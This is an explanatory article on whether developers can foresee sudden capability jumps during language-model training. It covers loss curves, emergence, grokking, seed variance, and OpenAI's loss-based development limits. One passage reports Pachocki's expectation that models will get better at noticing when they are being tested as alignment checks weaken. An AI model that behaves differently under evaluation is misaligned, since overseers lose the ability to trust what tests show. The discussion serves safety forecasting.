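# Can a developer see a capability jump coming during a training run?

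## What would count as a warning from inside a training run?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and estimates what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, a developer gives the weights random starting values, and an automatic procedure then adjusts them a little at a time using a very large body of data. Over the run, the model goes from producing gibberish to writing working code, and some of its abilities appear within a small fraction of that run. Developers would like to know about such a change before it happens. They can do so only if something they can measure during the run reliably changes before the ability does.

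### From random weights to a trained model

At each training step, the model receives a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more likely. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, consists almost entirely of repeating this step. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on language models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, describes a modest example with 100,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or about 210 billion tokens in total, on 64 processors.

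The loss is the model's average prediction error. For a single token, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If p was one half, the error is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If p was one in a hundred, it is 4.6 nats, and if p was one, it is zero. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. The two numbers carry the same information, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats them as interchangeable in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

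Every so often the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that step. The developer can use it to resume after a crash, and anyone with access can test it or train it further. In *Closing the Loop*, the second stage of training starts from the checkpoint at step 100,000 and continues for 47,684 steps on better data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes a setup with 24 problems per step and 16 answers to each. A mathematics answer earns a reward only if it is correct, while code earns a reward in proportion to the tests it passes. If all 16 answers to a problem score the same, comparing them teaches the model nothing,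 so the developers swap the problem for another. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A developer who watches only that loss will therefore miss whatever RL adds.

### Cheap readings and expensive ones

The training procedure has to compute the loss to adjust the weights, so logging it at every step adds almost no work. The same is true of logging statistics on the size of the adjustments, the speed of the run and the health of the hardware. The ZGCM-1 developers monitored quantities like these continuously.

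Finding out what the model can do takes more work, because someone has to load a checkpoint and test it on data it wasn't trained on. The ZGCM-1 developers ran a series of checkpoints through the same tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding. They also briefly trained some checkpoints on worked examples before testing them, since a raw checkpoint may not show everything it could do after a little extra training. Scores rose at different times in different subjects and fluctuated most in mathematics and coding.

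Researchers can also measure what happens inside the checkpoint. A course page from the Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, lists several ways to do this. Researchers can train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to see whether a concept is readable there, or switch off a component and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also track which earlier tokens each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, draws on.

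The spacing between saved checkpoints limits how precisely a developer can date a change. The Pythia models, a public family that researchers use to study training, have checkpoints at the start, at powers of two up to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to date the arrival of an ability in these models to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it. An internal change that came 300 steps before the ability could easily fall in the same gap, and the checkpoints wouldn't show that it came first.

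Test scores can reveal problems that the loss doesn't. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights that the company trained on 384 processors for nearly a month, on 11 trillion tokens. About 1 trillion tokens in, the loss was falling and test scores were rising. But the team had kept checkpoints from an earlier model with only 1.7 billion weights, and the smaller model had scored better at the same point in training. The cause was a bug that gave separate parts of the model the same random starting values, and the team restarted the run. No new ability was involved, but anyone monitoring for new abilities faces the same difficulty, because the average loss can look healthy and test scores may mean little without an earlier run to compare them with.

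### A smooth average made of sudden changes

During pretraining the loss usually falls smoothly, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, starts from this mismatch, and it is the reason that forecasting is hard. A capability jump, in the sense that matters here, is a rise in a specific ability that is fast compared with the length of the run. (How many jumps are real and how many come from the way a test is scored is a matter of dispute.)

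The loss can fall smoothly even when an ability appears suddenly, because the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions. Suppose that a new ability matters for one token in every 5,000 and cuts the error on those tokens by 5 nats, which is a large improvement. The overall loss falls by only 0.001 nats, which is easy to miss in the normal variation between batches. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) makes the general point that many S-shaped drops, each with its own timing, can add up to a smooth curve, and that the more drops there are, the harder each one is to see. On this view, a smooth loss curve is not evidence that the model is learning smoothly.

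When an ability appears can also depend on the seed, the random starting point that makes two otherwise identical runs differ. *PolyPythias* (2025), which extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Individual abilities are less consistent. Baherwani and colleagues gave the models a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat and checked whether they predicted the right continuation. At the two largest of five sizes, all ten seeds learned to do this by the end of training. At smaller sizes, some seeds never did, and the others learned it at widely different steps. A developer therefore cannot expect an ability to appear at the same step as it did in a previous run.

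Researchers also use the word "emergence" when large models have an ability that smaller models lack. This is a comparison between finished models, not a change over time within one run. The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 also compare finished models. They cover 13 models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since early 2026 the loss has fallen from model to model about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Each model contributes only one point to this trend, which cannot show what happened during its training. The two kinds of emergence may still be connected. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire the same abilities earlier on average, so some abilities that seem to require a certain size may be ones that smaller models had not reached when their runs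 ended.

### Four tests for a warning

A precursor is a measurable change that comes before the ability shows in behaviour. Plenty of things change before any given ability appears, if only because everything in a model changes during training, so a precursor becomes a useful warning only if it passes some further tests:

1. The alarm comes before the behaviour.
2. The developer knows roughly how long before.
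3. The developer knows how often the alarm goes off for nothing.
4. The alarm identifies the ability that is coming.

The first test requires a date for the ability itself, meaning the training step at which it appeared. Howe at one point used the step where the ability reached half of its highest level in that run. In one run, a single abnormally high reading late in training raised the maximum and made the date wrong. A live monitor could not use this rule either, because the maximum is unknown until the run ends. Howe switched to a fixed standard, which requires the model to predict repeated text better than fresh text by at least 2 nats per token, twice in a row.

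The lead time is then the step at which the ability arrives minus the step at which the alarm goes off. Steps are a convenient unit for researchers, but a developer needs to know how many hours there are to act. SmolLM3 trained on 11 trillion tokens in a month, at about 2.36 million tokens per step, which is nearly two steps a second. A thousand steps of notice would have given its developer about ten minutes.

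A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the ability never arrives, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs that set one off. If a researcher studies only runs where the ability arrived, any quantity that climbs during training will look like an excellent predictor. Howe therefore created runs where the ability could not arrive, by removing from the data whatever would have taught it or by using a network too shallow to support it. Runs that stopped too soon are harder to classify, because an alarm in one of them might have proved right with more training. A developer who watches for 100 abilities, none of which is on its way, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, should expect five false alarms per run. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but alarms would come later and there would be more misses, where the ability arrives without an alarm.

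Broad measures have the most trouble with the fourth test. A sign that something in the model is reorganising gives the developer a reason to look harder, but it doesn't show whether to test for skill in chemistry or in breaking into computers. A fall in the loss has the same weakness. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki's own list of difficulties with perplexity includes its distance from tests that a developer could act on.

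### Forecast, detection and hindsight

Suppose an internal measure starts to climb at step 50,000 of a run, the ability begins to show at step 51,000, and test scores level off at step 52,000. An alarm at step 50,100 is a forecast. An alarm at step 51,200 detects a jump already under way, which Howe calls a "nowcast". A researcher might also study the whole record after step 60,000 and identify a distinct stage that began at step 50,000. That may be good science, but it is not a warning. The measure the researcher used is a candidate for forecasting only if it would have set off an alarm at step 50,000, using only the data available by then and a threshold fixed in advance.

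Published results can blur these differences, because common ways of scoring a monitor ignore when it fires. The clearest example comes from a neighbouring field. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that watch a finished model as it writes and try to catch it falling into endless repetition. A response stuck in repetition continues until it hits the length limit, so a rule that checks only whether the response has reached that limit separates good responses from bad almost perfectly. But the rule fires at the last token, too late to prevent anything. The same problem can occur in training runs. In Howe's experiments, an alarm based on the loss was as good as an internal signal at ranking the runs by when the jump arrived, but it went off at roughly the same time as the jump.

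A developer who detects a jump within an hour of it happening can still pause and test the model before training it further or releasing it. But detection gives the developer no time to prepare before the model gains the ability.

### What hangs on the answer

If capability jumps have reliable precursors, a developer can have the right tests and safeguards in place, then stop a run and study the system before it becomes dangerous. Without such precursors, the first sign of a dangerous ability may be the dangerous behaviour itself, perhaps in a model the developer already uses for internal work. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research on how structures form inside models during training, argues that a model which suddenly gains a dangerous skill is much harder to contain than one that develops predictably.

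The survey is hopeful, suggesting that researchers might find levels of loss at which whole classes of ability tend to appear, and so learn when to expect them. Howe is hopeful on narrower grounds, arguing that forecasts already work for one well-understood ability in small models. Several sceptics doubt a particular measure more than the whole idea of a warning. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but flawed as the basis for a limit on development. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, add that developers could game it. Howe also gives some of the strongest reasons for caution, noting that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a developer at the frontier has a single run and no set of deliberate failures to compare it with.

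## Are capability jumps really sudden?

A model's test score can jump while the model improves steadily, because of how the test counts right answers. If that explained most capability jumps, a developer could see them coming by giving partial credit. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared models of different sizes and argued that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the reported jumps came from the choice of score. Their reasoning applies equally well to successive checkpoints of a single run.

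### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
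| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Removing the first three errors raises the score by 11 percentage points, and removing the next one and a half raises it by another 49. A developer who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. A small test makes this worse, because a model whose true score is 0.001 will get zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten, and will look as if it can't do the task at all.

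Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. When they marked four-digit additions and two-digit multiplications as right or wrong, accuracy jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, where an earlier researcher had marked the apparent jumps by hand. Over 92 per cent of those jumps appeared under two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model rates the right option highest. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but accuracy still fell with answer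 length roughly as the formula predicts.

A developer can forecast a jump in the share of fully correct answers from the trend in per-token accuracy. When per-token accuracy has climbed from 0.5 to 0.7, fewer than 3 per cent of ten-token answers are fully correct. The developer can extend the trend to estimate when per-token accuracy will reach 0.93, at which point about half of the answers will be fully correct.

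Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to make predictable. The 2023 paper had smoothed them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks, with some families represented by successive checkpoints of one model. They began with the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. On one science benchmark, this correlated closely with the amount of training computation (above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of questions. When they considered only the listed options and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, the share fell to about 40 per cent. Using the Brier score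 didn't restore it, and with accuracy the share was lower still.

The score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the right option doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, while the probability of one wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model now gets the question wrong, even though the right option has become more likely, because the wrong option is more likely still. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

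### Jumps that survive partial credit

Some jumps still appear under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two exam-style benchmarks by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three showed the same tipping point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, so one badly chosen score is unlikely to explain the change.

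Baherwani and colleagues also gave the Pythia models a number-repetition task, which is a cleaner case because it has no wrong options to complicate the score. Their companion article, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), reports that in one model with 410 million weights, the probability of the correct next number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6.

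Even this jump may be less abrupt than it looks. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the rise could have taken several hundred steps. Early progress can also be too small to see on an ordinary graph of probability. If the loss on that one token falls from 8 nats to 4, its probability rises only from 0.0003 to 0.02. A further fall to 0.5 nats raises it to 0.6. The result is therefore good evidence of a fast change in a run of 143,000 steps, but weaker evidence that the model made no progress beforehand.

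A practical objection to calling jumps a mirage is that many tasks are all-or-nothing. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning tasks often require a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps that must all succeed, the jump in the last column of the table is a real jump in what an attacker can do.

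Partial credit would still give some notice of a jump, but only to someone who knew which steps to score. Barak points out that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the 2023 paper doesn't explain which measures will jump, or when. Wei notes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that nobody has tested models on every possible task. Schaeffer and colleagues knew which tasks to re-score with smoother measures because others had already found the jumps. They also wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

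### Progress hidden in the weights

Partial credit doesn't help if the model's answers haven't started to improve, but the weights may already be moving steadily towards a solution. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a puzzle called sparse parity. A network receives a string of random bits, for example 50, and must output whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. The network isn't told which three positions matter, and there are 19,600 possibilities. Finding only two of them doesn't improve its guesses, because the third bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

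Many kinds of network solved the puzzle, and most showed the same pattern: a long stretch with the error near 50 per cent, then a rapid drop. Two results are evidence that the network wasn't just guessing until it got lucky, even though the pattern looks that way. If it had been, some runs should have succeeded early, but none did in a million trials. The time a run took also depended heavily on its initial weights and much less on the particular random examples it then received, which wouldn't happen with blind guessing.

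The relevant weights build up slowly from the start, because the average adjustment differs slightly between the positions that matter and those that don't. Barak and colleagues worked out the consequences exactly for a simplified network in which each of the three relevant weights grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, they stay equal, and their common value w obeys dw/dt = w². This gives w = 1/(1 − t), where t runs from 0 to 1 over the whole process. The weights reach 2 at the halfway point, 10 after 90 per cent of the time and 100 after 99 per cent. The answers stay close to chance until these weights outweigh the combined effect of all the irrelevant ones, which takes longer when there are more irrelevant positions. Barak and colleagues proved that, for long strings, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of 49 per cent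 or more.

They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually during the plateau, while the loss and accuracy stayed flat. This measure behaved differently when they trained on pure noise, and that comparison is a small version of the false-alarm test. Computing the measure doesn't require knowing the three positions. But this network had only one thing to learn, whereas a language model's weights move for many reasons at once, so the same measure would not identify the ability that was coming.

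### What happens inside a network before it groks

Grokking is a network's late and sudden shift from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the whole training set at every step. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

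The finished network turned out to use trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations, and going past 113 simply means going round again. In detail, the circuit works like this:

1. For an input a, the network computes sin(wa) and cos(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. It does the same for b.
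2. It combines them with the school identity cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)), and a matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.
4. It adds up the results for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At the correct answer all five waves peak together, and elsewhere they largely cancel.

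Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made performance much worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved it, cutting the loss by 70 per cent.

They then used the same deletions to look back through training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain, and it falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes good enough to work alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those five are missing. A network that has purely memorised its examples hardly needs them, so the excluded loss rises when the network begins to rely on the circuit. Together the two measures divide training into three phases:

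| Steps | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | flat | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Weight decay, a standard setting that continually shrinks the weights, seems to drive this change. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. By step 9,400 the circuit is in place, but the memorised answers still interfere with it on new pairs. Performance on those pairs improves suddenly when weight decay removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network did not grok this task.

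The ability had been developing for about 8,000 steps before it showed, but this was only visible in hindsight. Computing the restricted or excluded loss requires knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished network. They also tracked two measures that don't require knowing the frequencies. One was how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, but that climbed sharply only during cleanup, at the same time as the jump. The other was the total size of the weights, which did shrink beforehand, but shrinkage doesn't show which ability is forming, or whether one is forming at all. Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

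*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says that researchers still typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists predicting the delay before grokking as an open question.

It is also unclear how closely grokking resembles what happens in pretraining. Grokking occurs when a network has few enough examples to memorise. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappears, and both drop sharply together some way into training. That is closer to the Pythia case, where the evidence for a long hidden build-up is weaker. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns (the record of which earlier tokens each attention head draws on) from the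 first checkpoint that had an ability into the one just before it. Copying the patterns of a handful of heads recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the network must have been nearly ready to support it. But the missing patterns appeared at about the same time as the ability. Again, the experiment needs a later checkpoint, which a developer doesn't have in the middle of a run.

### Same recipe, different abilities

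Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, depending on whether they had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. Larger models succeeded in more of their runs, so the average score rose fairly smoothly with size, while the most common score jumped from low to high.

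An average over runs, such as the average loss, can change smoothly even if every run changes in jumps. If ten runs each acquire an ability abruptly but at different times, their average climbs in ten small steps. With a thousand runs, it would look like a gentle slope that no individual run followed. Zhao and colleagues compared sizes and data mixtures rather than moments within a run, but the same arithmetic applies, and the Pythia runs did differ in their timing.

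The split between the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so harsh scoring alone does not explain it. They found the same split in a language model with half a billion weights. Training 80 copies from scratch would have cost too much, so they took a finished model, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, and retrained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some copies scored close to zero and others reached 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing, or more. When the questions made up over 20 per cent, every copy scored around chance or better. The ability being tested was modest, though, because the failing copies had mostly just not relearned to answer in the multiple-choice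 format.

Broad averages vary much less between runs. *PolyPythias* found only two outliers in average accuracy among its fifty runs, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden temporary rises in the loss. Yet runs with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement on a standard scale, so runs with similar averages can get different questions right. The timing of some specific abilities may also vary less than that of others. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that induction heads, the components that continue a repeated pattern, appeared at similar times across three seeds.

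A frontier developer can't settle the question by repeating the run, because that would cost too much. Even for the original Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion weights, *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. The developers trained one copy of each model instead.

Small models take little enough compute to train many times, and doing so could be worthwhile. In the addition experiments, a few runs succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did. Suppose an ability appears in one in ten runs at some small size. A developer who trains one model of that size will probably miss it and conclude that the ability is still far off, but one who trains thirty will almost certainly see it. Seeing it would show that the ability is within reach, and larger models tend to acquire abilities earlier and more reliably, but the developer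 still wouldn't know when the ability would appear during the large run.

The overall loss would not show which group the big run belonged to either. In the multiple-choice experiment, the training losses of the 80 copies formed a single cluster even though their scores formed two. Pythia models of the same size also reached similar losses with different abilities.

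## Does the loss curve announce new abilities?

Two training runs can reach nearly the same loss and still produce models with different abilities. Even so, in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared limits on development. He supported the proposal with loss figures for OpenAI's models going back to 2022, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic published its own loss curve in response within two weeks. Outsiders can use both sets of figures to check how closely loss and ability move together in frontier models.

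### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had held back from training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.70 to 0.68.

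The differences look small because most tokens in a piece of code are easy to predict. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 per cent of them, such as closing brackets, have a loss of 0.1 nats each. For an overall loss of 0.91, the other 20 per cent must average 4.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.016 for the correct token. For an overall loss of 0.76, they must average 3.4 nats, or about 0.033. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 therefore about doubles the probability the model gives the correct token where the code is hard to predict.

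Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the range that worries Pachocki in five or six months at the faster rate, or about three years at the slower one.

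### The case for a limit based on loss

Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities arise mainly from progress on compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a computer can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. An average token takes up 1.43 bits at a loss of 0.99 nats, and 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76 nats. Pachocki sees most techniques in modern AI as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training one very good compressor.

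If that is right, the loss has an advantage over any list of tests. A chemistry test detects only skill in chemistry, but any skill that helps predict the text lowers the loss, including skills nobody thought to test for.

The loss would not show which skill the model had gained, and Pachocki doesn't claim that it would. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki writes of the next set of abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. Pachocki also expects the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse over the same range, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

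Under the limits proposed in response to that uncertainty, developers would commit not to train a model below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Such a limit could be useful even if it didn't help predict new abilities, but it depends on some relation between loss and ability that holds from one model to the next.

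### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan tested that relation on OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports the values in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
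| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. An industry-wide loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

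Much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the developer has measured the pretraining loss. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers improves it further, also without lowering the loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. The lower bound still has some use during pretraining. If the new model reaches the loss at which an earlier one could find security flaws, the developer should assume that the new one can be made to do so too.

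Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much ability developers add without lowering the loss. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, that were built on base models (the versions that exist after pretraining) with equal perplexity, a measure of loss. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose over time, at 52 per cent of the speed of the best open-weight models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

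Loss can also start falling faster without a matching jump in measured ability. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break in trend at that time. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. If OpenAI's models improved mainly at using many tokens until 2025, and then more at predicting single tokens, ability could have risen steadily while the loss first stood still and then dropped.

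The history of the models fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they are almost three years apart. Few people who used both would call them equally capable. Someone who tracked only the loss between 2023 and late 2025 would have concluded that capabilities had barely changed.

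The two measures can also move together. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher ability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A large drop in loss is therefore a good reason to expect a stronger model, though ability may still change when the loss is flat.

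### Reading the scale

Losses from different companies are hard to compare because each company cuts text into tokens differently. If two models predicted a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total error of 200 nats, the one that split it into 250 tokens would have a loss of 0.80 per token. The one that split it into 320 would have a loss of 0.63 and would look far better. Davidmanheim raised this objection on the day of OpenAI's announcement, since Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Dividing by characters instead gives both models the same loss, 0.2 nats per character, and several people at OpenAI quickly replied that this adjustment isn't difficult. A fair comparison would also need a shared test text. Until there is one, Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

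The same problem may affect OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokeniser (the program that cuts up the text) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens from the same text, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look weaker than it was, and part of the flat stretch before 2026 would not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole graph's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

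Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. A commenter on the METR analysis argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model known as Spud then arrived around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the curve is steep because a backlog is clearing, and it will level off when the backlog is gone. OpenAI's graph can't settle this because it plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against the computation used in training, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger runs.

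None of these problems is serious within a single run. The developer uses one tokeniser throughout and can score the same test text at every checkpoint, so the readings are comparable.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, and no model can remove that part of the error. If the lowest possible loss, or floor, for OpenAI's test text is 0.65, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 has eliminated more than half of the removable error. If the floor is 0.50, it has eliminated less than a quarter. The same fall in loss could therefore be a very large advance or a fairly modest one. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the proposal's weaknesses.

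They add that a developer could raise the loss on purpose. A model that never writes the letter Z might be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives some tokens in the real text a probability of zero and −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, though subtler versions might get through. A developer has a motive to do this if crossing a loss threshold has consequences it wants to avoid, but not if it uses the loss only as an internal alarm.

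### Do abilities switch on at a certain loss?

Research on smaller models gives some support to the idea that a model's loss matters more than how the model reached it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the 2024 paper that found tipping points under several scoring methods, compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. On certain tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, after which performance rose. The paper proposes defining an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack.

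Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, using checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench in which the model learns from examples in its prompt, they found that perplexity strongly predicted performance regardless of model size. They also found it more informative about behaviour than model size or the amount of computation.

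These findings are compatible with Kaplan's examples. The 2024 result holds for models that have only been pretrained and that share training data, a tokeniser and an architecture, whereas GPT-4o and o3 differ in what happened after pretraining. The findings are harder to reconcile with the Pythia runs that reached similar losses but had different abilities, though a benchmark score averages over many questions and can hide such differences.

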